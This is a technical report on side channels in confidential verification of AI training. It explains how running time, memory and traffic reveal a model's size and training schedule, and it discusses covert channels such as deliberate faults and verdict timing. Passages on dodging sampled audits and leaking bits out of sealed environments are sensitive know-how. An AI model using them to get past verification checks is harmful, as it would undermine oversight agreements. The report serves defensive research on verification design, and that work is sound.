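# Side channels in confidential verification of AI training: what running time, memory, power and network traffic reveal, and how to hide it

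## Confidential verification jobs and who can watch them run

Confidential verification of AI training means checking a developer's claims about how it trained a model without revealing the model, the training data or the code to the checker. Governments that agree to limit AI development might use it to confirm that a rival keeps to the limit, and a regulator might use it to confirm that a company trained on the data it listed. In the technical literature, the developer is the *prover* and the party checking its claims is the *verifier*. In many proposals, a sealed, monitored set of machines called the *auditing environment* re-runs part of the training, and the verifier learns only whether the result matches the prover's records.

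Sealing the machines controls what they output, but the job still takes time, fills memory, draws power and moves data between chips. These quantities grow with the size of the model or of its training batches, so someone who measures them can estimate numbers that the prover wanted to keep private. A *side channel* is a way for information to escape through how a computation runs rather than through its intended output.

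### Re-running a sample of the training

A language model is a large set of numerical weights, or parameters, which training adjusts in steps. In each step, the chips process one batch of text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and then update the weights once. For example, training a model with N = 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, in batches of B = 8 million tokens, takes 1.25 million steps.

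In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud propose that the prover keep a training transcript of the data, the code and settings, and a series of checkpoints (copies of the weights saved at intervals). A verifier can then start from one checkpoint, repeat the steps that led to the next, and compare the result with the saved copy. Repeating the whole run would be the most direct check, but they reject it as too expensive because a government that did it routinely would have to spend as much on computing as every AI developer combined.

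The verifier needs to check only a small sample of the records. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working draft by Cankaya from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, a non-profit that studies AI risk and governance), gives the standard formula. If a fraction p of the records is false and the verifier checks n at random, the chance of picking at least one false record is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With 300 checks, the verifier has a 95 percent chance of catching a prover who falsified 1 percent of the records.

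Suppose the prover in the example saved a checkpoint every 100 steps. This divides the run into 12,500 segments, so 300 checks cover 30,000 steps, or 2.4 percent of the training. Each check is one *verification job*. In the example, each job re-runs 100 steps, or 800 million tokens, on 512 Nvidia H100s, a common data-centre chip for AI.

A matching re-run does not prove that the prover did the work as declared. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, distinguish faithfulness (the declared work produces the claimed result) from uniqueness (nobody could feasibly have produced the declaration without doing the work). A dishonest prover could join records from two different runs. Only the segment at the join would fail to reproduce, and random sampling would probably miss it. To catch such cases, Choi and colleagues add tests that take less compute than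 re-running, so a verifier can run them on every segment. One checks whether the weights show recent memorisation of the data that the prover claims to have just used. Like re-running, these tests require access to the weights and the data. Choi and colleagues assumed that the prover could trust the verifier with both, and left confidentiality to later work. The auditing environment is meant to provide that confidentiality.

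### One job from challenge to verdict

Cankaya traces the procedure for a request to a deployed model, but his auditing environment can replay training steps too. For the example job it would go roughly like this:

1. While training runs, the verifier receives cryptographic hashes of the prover's records. A hash is a short fingerprint: the verifier cannot reconstruct the record from it, and the prover cannot later substitute a different record that fits. In Cankaya's design, simple devices on the network cables (network taps) compute the hashes, and the prover recomputes each one to confirm that the taps send out nothing else.
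2. At some later date the verifier picks a segment at random and sends this challenge into the auditing environment over a one-way link. The prover committed to its records before it could know which segment would come up.
3. The prover enters the starting checkpoint, the 100 batches and the claimed result. It adds the details that affect the arithmetic, namely the type of chip, the software versions, the batch size and the way it divided the work among chips. Computers inside the environment hash the records and compare the hashes with the old ones. If a record is missing or altered, the prover has failed the challenge and the job ends.
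4. The chips re-run the 100 steps.
5. The computers compare the new weights with the recorded ones.
6. If all is well, the verdict leaves the environment. By default it consists of little more than the hashes that the verifier asked about. After a violation it could point to the hashes of the suspicious data.

The comparison in step 5 can be approximate or exact. Choi and colleagues use a tolerance, because noise in the hardware makes two honest runs drift slightly apart. Write W₍ᵢ₋₁₎ and Wᵢ for the recorded checkpoints at the start and end of a segment, and Ŵᵢ for the weights that the re-run produced. The segment passes if

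$$\frac{\lVert \hat W_i - W_i \rVert_2}{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\lVert \hat W_i - W_{i-1} \rVert_2 + \lVert W_i - W_{i-1} \rVert_2\right)} < \epsilon$$

with high probability over the hardware noise. The numerator is the disagreement between the two runs, and the denominator is the average distance that the weights travelled during the segment.

Cankaya wants the results to match bit for bit, because any tolerated difference could carry a hidden message and because results from machines of different makes would otherwise conflict. He argues that the details from step 3 are enough to repeat the original additions in their original order. The demonstration he cites covers inference (running a finished model) with Qwen3 4B, a small model, so exact replay of a training segment on 512 chips would go well beyond it.

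The verifier sends the challenge and receives the verdict, so it can time the interval with its own clock. If the protocol fixes the segment length at 100 steps, the verifier can also work out the seconds per step and estimate the parameter count from that. In Cankaya's design, equipment under the prover's control retransmits each message in batches or at random moments, because the timing of a disclosure can leak information. His taps also don't send timestamps, because a malicious tap could hide data in the last few digits, which nobody could verify.

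### Two kinds of sealed environment

In Cankaya's preferred design, the auditing environment is inside the prover's data centre and is air-gapped, with no outside network connection except the controlled links for challenges and verdicts. It contains at least three small clusters, one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party. The clusters have different hardware, software and suppliers. Optical splitters copy every input to all three. Nothing leaves the environment until the outputs match, and the prover and verifier then receive the same copy. An attacker would have to find a weakness that all three clusters share.

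No party can fully vouch for a modern AI chip, even one it bought itself. Each party therefore uses a small, simple computer that passes the heavy arithmetic to fast chips and checks what they return. The small computer withholds the prover's claimed result from the chips, so a compromised chip cannot just copy it.

With full redundancy, the example job would need 512 chips in each of the three clusters, or 64 servers per cluster at eight chips per server. Cankaya mentions three server racks as a possible size for the whole environment, but this job would fit in them only if the parties accepted a much slower run on far fewer chips.

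In *confidential computing*, hardware in the processor encrypts and isolates a workload so that the owner of the computer cannot read it, and signs a statement, called an attestation, of which code ran. *PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, built from Intel processors with TDX (Intel's version of the feature) and Nvidia H100s. A requester names an operation, such as fine-tuning a model, and supplies a challenge. A protected virtual machine loads the inputs, hashes them, runs the operation on the processor and the GPU, and hashes the outputs. The hardware then signs the hashes and evidence about the GPU's configuration. A verifier can check the signed statement against reference values from the manufacturers without seeing the model or the dataset. The overhead stayed below 11 percent for common operations.

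Chantasantitam and colleagues assume that the attacker controls the host machine, including its disks, its peripherals and the software that creates the protected virtual machine and assigns GPUs to it. An operator with this control cannot read the weights, but it knows how many GPUs it assigned and how much memory it set aside, and it can log every disk read. The researchers put side channels outside the scope of their work and point to other defences, such as constant-time software (programs whose running time does not depend on secret values).

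Whether confidential computing is good enough depends on who distrusts whom. A company and its domestic regulator may both be willing to rely on Intel and Nvidia. Rival states probably would not, and the security record gives them some reason for doubt. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 alone in Intel's and AMD's confidential-computing and related security hardware. Scale was also an obstacle, at least until recently. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that confidential computing did not yet support workloads spread over several GPUs, although Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would.

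### Accidental and deliberate leaks

A side channel leaks information without anyone intending to send it. A larger model makes a job take longer, for example, so the running time can reveal something about the model's size. In a *covert channel*, somebody deliberately sends information through a route that was never meant for communication. A malicious program could pause for a long time to signal a one and for a short time to signal a zero.

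In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) imagined a customer who gives private data to a service program that somebody else owns, and asked how the customer could stop the program from passing the data to its owner. A verification job has much the same structure, with the prover as the customer and the verifier as the owner of the program. The program can leak data through the bill, because the owner must receive a copy and the program can encode data in the amount. Lampson estimated that restricting the form of the bill would reduce this leak to a few bits or tens of bits, but eliminating it takes more far-reaching measures. If the owner pays for the resources, the program can also encode data in its running time. It can also vary its ratio of computing to input and output, so that a second program on the same machine observes the change in performance. This channel is noisy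 and may be very slow, but a suitable code will get the message through as long as there is any effect on the second program's performance.

Lampson had only deliberate leaks in mind. He classed the bill as a "legitimate" channel, since the owner is entitled to one, and the system load as a covert channel. But an honest program's bill and load also depend on how much work it did, so both serve as side channels. His remedy applies to these too. The customer should set the bill and the load in advance, and the operating system should enforce them, if necessary by slowing the program down or adding spurious disk accesses. Lampson warned that enforcement might take a lot of resources, and suggested accepting some leakage but limiting it as a less demanding option.

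Recent literature uses the term "side channel" loosely. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) applies it to the ways a prover could smuggle data out of a data centre by radio, by sound or over the power lines. This report calls these covert channels.

This difference affects how much information can leak. In the example, every timing of an honest job gives information about the same few numbers, so repeated measurements mostly refine the first estimate. But a covert sender with access to the weights can send new information with each job. The verifier's device can even send the verifier one bit by deliberately returning a wrong result, which makes the clusters disagree and prevents a verdict. Cankaya proposes that the parties agree on a tolerable rate of such faults and suspect the device if the rate is exceeded.

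### Who can measure what

Several parties have some view of a job, and their views differ a good deal.

| Observer | Time | Memory | Traffic | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier outside the environment | Wait between challenge and verdict | None | Size and timing of the messages it exchanges with the environment | None |
| Operator of a shared cluster | Start and end of the job | Memory and number of chips assigned; reads from disk | Volume and rhythm between machines, even under encryption | Per server or rack, where sensors exist |
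| Verifier's device inside the enclosure | Every step | Everything it processes, including the weights | Everything that reaches it | Only with a suitable sensor |
| Reader of the power meter | Start, end and perhaps single steps, depending on how often the meter records | None directly | None directly | Total draw over time |
| Reader of the invoice | Chip-hours | Only if billed separately | Only if billed separately | Only if billed separately |

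The verifier outside sees the least but is the hardest to exclude, because it must receive a verdict at some point. The time it measures includes loading data and comparing results as well as the training steps, which makes its estimate somewhat less precise.

Whether the operator is a risk depends on who it is. In Cankaya's design, the prover owns the building, so the prover's secrets don't need to be hidden from the operator. They would need to be hidden from the operator of a commercial cloud. Baker and colleagues also describe a *trusted cluster*, possibly away from the prover's site, in which the verifier supplies, guards and operates the machines while the prover monitors and restricts what leaves. The verifier's staff could then note the memory use and power draw without touching the output.

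A verifier's device inside the enclosure has the unencrypted weights, so it does not need to infer N. The risk is that it could send information out through the wording or timing of the verdict, deliberate faults, or a physical signal that crosses the walls.

Baker and colleagues want verifiers to measure the power draw of the prover's data centres to check that the declared jobs account for all the computing done there. If the same sensors cover the auditing environment, the agreement itself creates a side channel for the verifier.

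### Secret facts and declared facts

Hiding a number takes computing time or hardware, which is wasted if the prover has to publish the number anyway. A developer like the one in the example would normally want to protect the parameter count, the number of training tokens, the number of steps and the batch size. A competitor could use them to work out the outline of the training recipe and estimate fairly well what the model costs to run. Tokens equal steps times batch size, so an observer who learns any two of these three can calculate the other.

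A treaty may well make other facts public. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, discuss inspectors who count the chips in each data centre, operators who keep a registry of what the chips did, and a limit on each training run's total computation. They note that the size of training runs was also a focus of domestic policy in the European Union's AI Act and the United States' Executive Order 14110 (since rescinded). Under such rules, the number and type of chips in the example, 512 H100s, would hardly be secret, and a cautious prover should assume that every observer knows them.

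Total computation is less clear-cut, because an agreement can require either the exact figure or only a statement that it is below a limit. Petrie and colleagues propose hardware that could certify a statement such as "this model was trained with less than *X* total FLOP" (floating-point operations) without revealing the true value. For the example run, the true value is about 6 × 10²⁴, by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token. If the prover must declare that figure, anyone who estimates the parameter count N from a side channel can calculate the number of tokens. If the prover declares only that the run stayed below 10²⁵, the same observer learns that the model saw at most 17 trillion tokens, which leaves the real figure of 10 trillion fairly well hidden.

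The records can reveal the number of training steps before any job runs. If the verifier receives one hash per checkpoint and knows that the checkpoints are 100 steps apart, then 12,500 hashes mean 1.25 million steps. The prover could avoid this by combining all the hashes into one and having the auditing environment use the verifier's random number to choose a segment.

### Kilobits in one place, single bits in another

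MIRI's 2026 work sets very different limits on leakage for the prover's ordinary servers and for the auditing environment. At the servers, the concern is that the prover could run undeclared work and send out the results undetected. MIRI considers single-digit kilobits per second of covert capacity tolerable there. At 5 kilobits per second, it would take more than three years to copy the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model stored at 8 bits each. Accepting that much leakage makes the defences far cheaper. MIRI estimates that the parts would cost less than 1 percent of the price of the cluster, but it bases its confidence on a three-week research sprint and has not tested the defences on real hardware.

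The verifier controls programmable devices in the auditing environment that work directly on weights, training data and customer data. Cankaya writes that "even single-digit bits of leakage can be consequential" there. He considers it practical to limit leakage this strictly because the environment is small enough to guard far more closely than a whole data centre.

He gives no calculation for the claim, but one can be made from the example. Leakage in bits is the base-2 logarithm of the number of cases that an observer can tell apart. If an observer knows only that the model has between 1 billion and 10 trillion parameters, intervals of 10 percent divide that range into about 97 cases. The base-2 logarithm of 97 is 6.6, so seven bits are enough to reveal the parameter count to within about 10 percent. The weights of the same model, at 16 bits each, take up 1.6 trillion bits. A channel of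 5 kilobits per second would need ten years to carry the weights, but less than two thousandths of a second to carry the parameter count. A limit on the channel's rate that protects the weights from theft therefore does not hide the model's size.

This also makes the allowance for faults harder to set. Cankaya leaves open how much leakage the parties should accept from technical failures and retries. A malicious device that can choose whether to fail in each of seven jobs can send seven bits.

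## Estimating model size and training length from duration

An observer can learn most of the seven bits that reveal a model's parameter count from the running time of a single verification job. The observer only has to rearrange the formula that developers use to plan training runs, then enter the job's duration, the number and type of chips, and a guess at utilisation, the share of their peak arithmetic rate that the chips achieved.

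### From parameters to minutes

Most of the arithmetic in training is multiplying data by weights. As a token passes forward through the model, each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition, or 2 operations. The backward pass, which works out how to change the weights, takes 2 operations per parameter to carry the error signal back through the layers and 2 more to compute the change to each weight. The total is 6 operations per parameter per token. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) uses this rule to estimate the compute needed to train *dense* models, which apply all their parameters to every token.

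Timings in *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) allow a rough check of this breakdown. They cover two models, each fine-tuned in full and then with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. Freezing the weights removes nearly all of the last 2 operations, so LoRA should take a little over four sixths (67 percent) as long as full fine-tuning. It took 72 percent as long for Llama-3.1-8B and 69 percent for Qwen3-14B.

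A training step processes B tokens, so it costs 6NB operations. If a job runs k steps on C chips with a peak rate of P operations per second each, at utilisation u, it lasts

$$t = \frac{6NBk}{C \, P \, u}$$

In the running example, N is 100 billion and B is 8 million, so one step takes 4.8 × 10¹⁸ operations. An H100 peaks at 989 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. At 40 percent utilisation, 512 H100s finish a step in about 24 seconds and the 100-step job in about 40 minutes.

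### From minutes to parameters

Solving for N gives

$$N = \frac{t \, C \, P \, u}{6Bk}$$

If the observer knows everything on the right except u, the relative error in N equals the relative error in u. If the true utilisation is 40 percent, a guess of 50 percent puts the example model at 125 billion parameters, and a guess of 30 percent puts it at 75 billion. If the observer knows only that utilisation was between 30 and 50 percent, the timing still narrows the model's size to one of about 18 equal intervals on a log scale from 1 billion to 10 trillion parameters, which reveals 4.2 bits.

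An observer who doesn't know the batch size can recover only the product NB. A model of 50 billion parameters with batches of 16 million tokens would take as long as the example, and so would one of 200 billion with batches of 4 million. The observer can tell these models apart with a memory reading. The protocol can also accidentally reveal N if it defines a segment as a fixed number of tokens instead of steps, because the observer then knows Bk and can calculate N without knowing B.

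Even the product is worth hiding, because a verifier can use it to calculate the total computation. Suppose the verifier knows from counting hashes that the run has 12,500 segments. At 40 minutes each on 512 chips, they add up to 4.2 million chip-hours. Multiplying by the peak rate and by 40 percent utilisation gives 6 × 10²⁴ operations, which is the true figure for the whole run, and the verifier does not need N, B or k to calculate it. A prover that had agreed to declare only "less than 10²⁵" would have disclosed the real number, to within the error in utilisation. Developers also use this calculation. *EngGPT2* (2026), the report on a language model of that name, multiplies GPU-hours by peak rate and observed utilisation to get 5.7 × 10²² operations, and uses the result to classify the model under the EU's AI Act.

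Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives enough figures to try the inversion on a large recent model. The company trained Beam on 23.8 trillion tokens in 21.9 days, using 6,144 Nvidia GB300 chips with a peak rate of 2,250 trillion operations per second each. The chips spent 77 percent of that time on steps that counted towards the final model, at an average utilisation of 18 percent. From these figures, the formula gives 25.4 billion parameters, while Beam actually uses 23.4 billion for each token. This test favours the method because Reflection AI calculated the utilisation from the parameter count. An outsider who assumed 40 percent utilisation would have estimated 56 billion parameters.

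### How well an observer can guess utilisation

Recent published figures differ by a factor of seven. The runs in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering training data, averaged 558 trillion operations per second on each H100. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), which describes a family of Portuguese models, reports 144 trillion on each A100, an older chip with a peak of 312 trillion. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) cites 38 to 43 percent of peak for Meta's Llama 3.1, close to the 40 percent in the running example.

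| Training run | Chips | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| *Deep Ignorance* | 128 H100s | 56% |
| 7-billion-parameter test model in *Tucano 2 Cool* | 256 A100s | 46% |
| Llama 3.1, as cited in *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* | H100s | 38–43% |
| *EngGPT2*, main figures | A100s | 21% average, 31% at best |
| Beam, main training (Reflection AI) | 6,144 GB300s | 21% once steady, 18% average |
| Beam, with 32,000-token contexts | GB300s | 13.7% |
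| Beam, with 512,000-token contexts | GB300s | 7.7% |

A real observer would rarely be so uncertain, because it would know the type of chip and roughly what kind of model was being trained. It could also rent the same chips and time its own models. A verifier may already have done much of this work. Baker and colleagues propose that verifiers use the same duration formula to account for a data centre's chip-hours, dividing the declared operations by peak rate and utilisation. The verifier would estimate the best achievable utilisation from data on similar jobs or from a model of the hardware, though the paper warns that significant error bars may remain. If the verifier could narrow utilisation to the Llama 3.1 range, it would place the example model between 95 and 108 billion parameters, which narrows the possibilities to about one in 75 and so reveals 6.2 bits.

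Short jobs are harder to judge than long ones. Whenever Beam's training restarted from a checkpoint, the software took a median of 4.2 minutes to initialise. Reflection AI found that utilisation then took a median of 34 minutes to reach 90 percent of its plateau and 50 minutes to reach 95 percent. If a verification job, which also starts from a checkpoint, behaved the same way, the 40-minute job in the example would end shortly after utilisation reached 90 percent of its plateau, and an observer who used the steady figure would overestimate N. The climb may well be shorter on 512 chips than on 6,144.

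### Comparing one job with another

An observer who can time several jobs doesn't need to know utilisation at all. If two jobs run the same number of steps with the same batch size on the same chips, then

$$\frac{t_1}{t_2} = \frac{N_1}{N_2} \cdot \frac{u_2}{u_1}$$

When two jobs have equal utilisation, the utilisation terms cancel, and the ratio of the jobs' durations equals the ratio of their parameter counts. An observer who knows the model size for one job, for example because it used an open-weight model, can then convert every other duration into a parameter count. Without such a reference, the observer still learns relative sizes, such as that the prover's new model is twice as large as its last one.

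Jin and colleagues measured how long two models took to fine-tune on 2,048 samples with the same type of GPU. Llama-3.1-8B took 62.8 seconds and Qwen3-14B took 114.9 seconds, a ratio of 1.83. An observer who knew only these times and that the first model had 8 billion parameters would estimate from this ratio that the second had 14.6 billion, about 5 percent above its nominal size. The estimate is close even though the two models split the same text into different numbers of tokens.

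The accuracy of the ratio method depends on how steady utilisation is. In *Deep Ignorance*, the standard deviation of the average rate across training runs was 0.3 percent of the mean. When Meta trained Llama 3, throughput varied by 1 to 2 percent with the time of day, according to a remark quoted by Baker and colleagues. So for similar jobs, the ratio may be accurate to within a percent or two. The error can be much larger when jobs differ. Utilisation on Beam fell by almost two thirds between its main training and its longest contexts, and someone using the ratio method would mistake that fall for a much larger model.

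The method also works within a single training run, because the verifier picks the segments and can plot their durations against their position in the run. The parameter count normally stays the same throughout, but developers often increase the batch size as training proceeds. If every segment has 100 steps and an early one takes half as long as a late one, the early one's batches were probably half the size. The switch to longer contexts would also affect the durations. At the utilisation that Reflection AI reports, replaying a given number of Beam's tokens would take about 1.5 times as long in the 32,000-token phase as in the main training, and 2.7 times as long in the 512,000-token phase. Three hundred random checks would therefore reveal a fair amount about the training schedule.

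Varying the number of steps removes another source of error. A job has a fixed start-up time t₀, in which it loads and hashes the checkpoint, and then a constant time τ per step:

$$t = t_0 + k\tau$$

If start-up takes 4.2 minutes, as it did for Beam, an observer who ignores it will overestimate the size of the example model by about 11 percent. The observer can correct for this by also timing a 200-step job, because the difference between the two durations is the time for exactly 100 steps. An observer with a power meter may be able to see the individual steps and not need the second job. Jin and colleagues timed verification jobs that replayed four layers of Qwen3-14B in a protected environment. Eight steps took 77.5 seconds and sixteen took 122.1, which gives 5.6 seconds per step and 33 seconds of fixed time. Dividing the first duration by eight would give 9.7 seconds per step, which is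 far too high. Because these jobs covered only four layers, the time per step depends on the size of those layers, and the observer would also need the model's total number of layers to get N.

The subtraction also removes the effect of the slow climb in utilisation, as long as both jobs last longer than the climb. Both jobs then lose the same amount of time to it, and that time becomes part of t₀. For the example model, the verifier would compare jobs of 200 and 300 steps, if the protocol lets it ask for them.

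Hardware faults would interfere little with these estimates. Beam's training needed 103 recoveries in about 20 days of effective running time. At the same rate per chip, 512 chips would have a fault about every 56 hours, so three or four of the 300 jobs in the example would run long. An observer would ignore them as outliers.

### Models and settings that shift the estimate

Many of the largest models are now *mixture-of-experts* models, in which each token passes through only a few of many parallel blocks of weights. The duration of a job depends on the parameters that each token uses, known as active parameters, so an observer can infer little about the rest from it. Beam has 501.3 billion parameters in total but only 23.4 billion active ones, so an observer who inferred the active count exactly and mistook it for the total would be too low by a factor of 21. The active count is still worth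 protecting, because it largely determines how much arithmetic a developer needs to serve each token. An observer who can measure memory use as well as time may also recover the total.

Attention, the part of the model that compares each token with earlier ones, adds work that the factor of 6 leaves out. If the software skips comparisons with later tokens, the extra work is roughly S/(12d) of the 6N operations, where S is the sequence length in tokens and d is the width of the model's layers. For a dense model of 100 billion parameters, which might have a width of about 10,000, attention would add about 3 percent at 4,000 tokens but double the work at 130,000. The effect is larger in small models because they are narrower. *ForgeTrain* (2026), which describes training software written by AI, reports that with 4,096-token sequences, attention accounts for 18.8 percent of all operations in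 a model of 0.5 billion parameters and 26.5 percent in one of 130 million. An observer who attributed all the work to parameters would overestimate the size of the larger model by 23 percent. For Beam, the share was only about 2 percent in the main training, where tokens could not attend across document boundaries.

Some jobs also do part of the arithmetic twice. The backward pass needs activations, the intermediate results of the forward pass. To save memory, the software can discard them and recompute them later. Repeating the whole forward pass adds 2 operations per parameter per token, for a total of 8. An observer who assumes 6 and has the right figure for how busy the chips were will then overestimate N by a third. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), which estimates the emissions of AI training, gives a usual range of 5 to 8 operations per parameter per token.

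*Model* utilisation counts only the operations that the model requires, while *hardware* utilisation also counts repeated operations. Scher and Thiergart write that the difference is very important for estimating the size of a workload, and that hardware utilisation is easier to measure from outside because model utilisation requires the number of tokens processed. It is not always clear which of the two a published figure measures. The test model in *Tucano 2 Cool* processed 774,000 tokens per second, which at 6 operations per token for each of 7 billion parameters comes to 127 trillion operations per second per chip, or 41 percent of peak. The reported rate of 144 trillion must include something else, perhaps attention or a parameter count somewhat above 7 billion. Putting that rate into the formula would give 7.9 billion parameters.

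Verification can itself slow a job down. If the re-run must match the original bit for bit, as Cankaya wants, the chips have to add numbers in a prescribed order, and the deterministic software that does this tends to be slower, though it is hard to say by how much. Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OVIG*, tolerate small numerical differences instead, and report that their system adds 14.3 percent to the computation of unverified training, while deterministic replay adds 4.75 times as much, or about 68 percent. But the 68 percent covers the entire system, including the re-runs, so it doesn't measure how much longer one job takes. The slowdown affects an observer's estimate only if the observer doesn't know the job uses deterministic software, because otherwise it can time the same software on its own chips.

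The choice of optimiser, the rule that turns error signals into new weights, can affect how long small jobs take. Using batches of only 16 samples, Jin and colleagues verified eight steps of four layers of Llama-3.1-8B in 48.2 seconds with plain gradient descent and 83.0 seconds with AdamW, which stores two extra numbers for each parameter. Loading, hashing and updating the optimiser's numbers takes the same time for any batch size, so it would be a very small share of the running time with batches of 8 million tokens.

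Model size and training length are probably hardest to estimate from duration for reinforcement learning, in which the model generates text and learns from a score. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* counts 8 operations per parameter for each generated token, or 10 if a second copy of the model is used as a reference. Generation also uses the chips inefficiently. *EngGPT2* reports highly variable utilisation, consistently well below 10 percent, for the phases after the main training.

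### Sampled re-runs and whole-dataset scans

So far the observer has learned about the model and the size of a step. Whether it also learns the number of steps and the dataset size depends on what the job does.

The running time of a job that reads the whole dataset reveals the dataset's size. Baker and colleagues suggest several audits of this kind, such as counting how often each token occurs, or running an existing model over the data to check that the text looks as expected. Suppose the verifier supplies a reference model of 1 billion parameters and the job runs it over all 10 trillion tokens. A forward pass takes 2 operations per parameter for each token, so the job needs 2 × 10²² operations and takes about 27 hours on the 512 chips. Each further trillion tokens would add 2.7 hours. The verifier knows the reference model and can measure its speed on identical chips, so the number of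 tokens is the only unknown. The resulting estimate is better than any the verifier could get by timing the prover's own model.

The time taken to scan the whole training log can also reveal the length of training. If the memorisation test of Choi and colleagues takes one minute per segment, testing 12,500 segments takes nearly nine days. An observer who has also timed the test on a single segment can divide the total time by the time per segment to get the number of segments, then multiply by 100 steps per segment to get the number of training steps.

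Re-running a fixed sample leaks neither number. Three hundred segments of the example take 198 hours in total, and they would take just as long if the training run had been ten times longer. The observer needs a further fact to get from the sample to the total, such as the number of hashes or the prover's declared computation. (A job that stops at the first mismatch reveals something else, namely roughly where the mismatch was.)

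The sampling rule can reveal the number of segments in the training run. In the scheme of Jin and colleagues, the client checks a fixed fraction of the segments. If the agreed fraction were 2.4 percent and an observer counted 300 checking jobs, it would know that there were 12,500 segments. Checking a fixed number of segments instead avoids this with almost no loss of security, because the chance of catching a cheat hardly depends on the length of the run. In the scheme of Su and colleagues, the length is already public, since the customer publishes the dataset and the number of steps before the training begins. That suits a company that pays someone else to train its model, but not a developer that wants to keep its recipe secret.

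The provider can also learn about the client's checks from their timing. Jin and colleagues warn that if checks begin during training, a dishonest provider can watch when they happen and learn how often, and perhaps where, the client tends to look. It could then cheat in places that seem less likely to be checked. They recommend starting checks only after the provider has committed to all its records.

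### Proving time

Instead of letting anyone re-run the training, the prover could supply a *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows cryptographically that a computation gave the claimed result without revealing anything else about the secret inputs. That guarantee covers only the content of the proof, and generating the proof still takes longer for larger computations, so a verifier who measures the wait between its request and the proof can estimate N much as before. In place of peak rate and utilisation, the verifier would use the number of operations proved per second, which it could get by running the same proof software on models of known size.

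For now this matters only for small computations. Jin and colleagues cite a system that needs up to 15 minutes of extra time to prove that a model with 13 billion parameters processed a single token. A forward pass for one token in such a model takes 26 billion operations, while the 100-step segment in the example takes 4.8 × 10²⁰. If proving time grew in proportion to the number of operations, proving the segment would take about half a million years. Slow proving has also limited VeriLoRA, a proof system for training, to LoRA, which changes only a small part of the parameters.

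Duration is easier to hide with proofs than with re-runs, because the prover generates proofs on its own machines, away from the verifier's devices, and can hold a finished proof back until an agreed time. The prover may also have less to hide. In many proof systems the verifier has to know the structure of the computation, including the dimensions of the layers, and can work out the parameter count from those without any timing information.

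## Estimating model size from memory use and communication volume

A job's duration gives an observer only the product of the parameter count N and the batch size B. Memory and traffic readings can separate the two, because much of what a training job stores and sends takes a fixed number of bytes per parameter, however many tokens are in the batch. These readings also don't depend on utilisation, but to interpret them the observer has to work out which number formats the software uses and how it divides the model among the chips.

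The cluster's operator gets most of these readings, and other users of the same machines may get some. These readings therefore matter most when the job runs in a commercial cloud or on a trusted cluster.

### Sixteen bytes per parameter

Developers usually train large models in *mixed precision*: the chips do most of the arithmetic on 16-bit numbers and keep 32-bit copies of the numbers that need more accuracy. A common rule for updating the weights is the Adam optimiser. For each weight it keeps two running averages (moments), one of the gradient, which is the error signal for that weight, and one of the gradient's square. Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019), in *ZeRO*, itemise the memory that this takes:

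| Item | Bytes per parameter | Running example (N = 100 billion) | Needed in a checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight, 16-bit | 2 | 0.2 TB | No |
| Gradient, 16-bit | 2 | 0.2 TB | No |
| Master weight, 32-bit | 4 | 0.4 TB | Yes |
| First moment, 32-bit | 4 | 0.4 TB | Yes |
| Second moment, 32-bit | 4 | 0.4 TB | Yes |
| Total | 16 | 1.6 TB | 1.2 TB |

An observer who knows that a job's model data occupies 1.6 terabytes can divide by 16 bytes per parameter to get 100 billion parameters. But according to *Scaling Large Language Model Training on Frontier with Low-Bandwidth Partitioning* (2025), some software stores the optimizer's moments in 16 bits, which lowers the total to 12 bytes per parameter. An observer who still divided by 16 would then underestimate the parameter count by a quarter.

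Activations are a bigger complication. The memory they need is proportional to the number of tokens that the chips process at once. Rajbhandari and colleagues estimate that a model of 100 billion parameters needs about 60 gigabytes of activations for 32 sequences, even if the software recomputes most of them. At 1,024 tokens per sequence, that is 1.8 megabytes per token, or about 15 terabytes for the example's whole batch of 8 million tokens, nine times as much as the model data. Software normally processes the batch in smaller pieces and reuses the memory, but the observer doesn't know how large the pieces are.

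The best time to measure memory use is between two training steps, when the software no longer needs the activations. But an operator may not be able to see memory use drop at that point. As Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) explain in *CloakLM*, PyTorch, a widely used software library, reserves large regions of GPU memory and reuses them to avoid frequent memory requests to the GPU. An operator who sees only the reserved amount would see a figure close to peak use throughout the job.

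Temporary buffers and fragmentation add to the error. Rajbhandari and colleagues saw jobs run out of memory with over 30 percent of it still free, because the free memory was in pieces too small to use. The largest model they could run on a given set of GPUs with one version of their system was about 18 percent smaller than the formula allowed. An observer who assumed that model data filled those GPUs completely would have overestimated N by 22 percent.

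The number of chips gives only an upper limit on model size. The 512 H100s in the example have 80 gigabytes of memory each, or 41 terabytes in total, which is enough for 2.6 trillion parameters at 16 bytes each.

### Counting the copies

The chips may also hold more than one copy of the model. In plain *data parallelism*, every device has a full copy and processes its own share of the batch. Rajbhandari and colleagues designed ZeRO to remove the duplicates by dividing, or *sharding*, the weights, gradients and moments among the devices. A model of 7.5 billion parameters on 64 GPUs takes up 120 gigabytes on each GPU without sharding. This falls to 31.4 gigabytes if the GPUs shard the master weights and moments, 16.6 if they also shard the gradients, and 1.9 if they shard everything. An observer who reads the memory of one GPU but mistakes the kind of sharding could therefore misestimate the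 model's size by a factor of up to 64.

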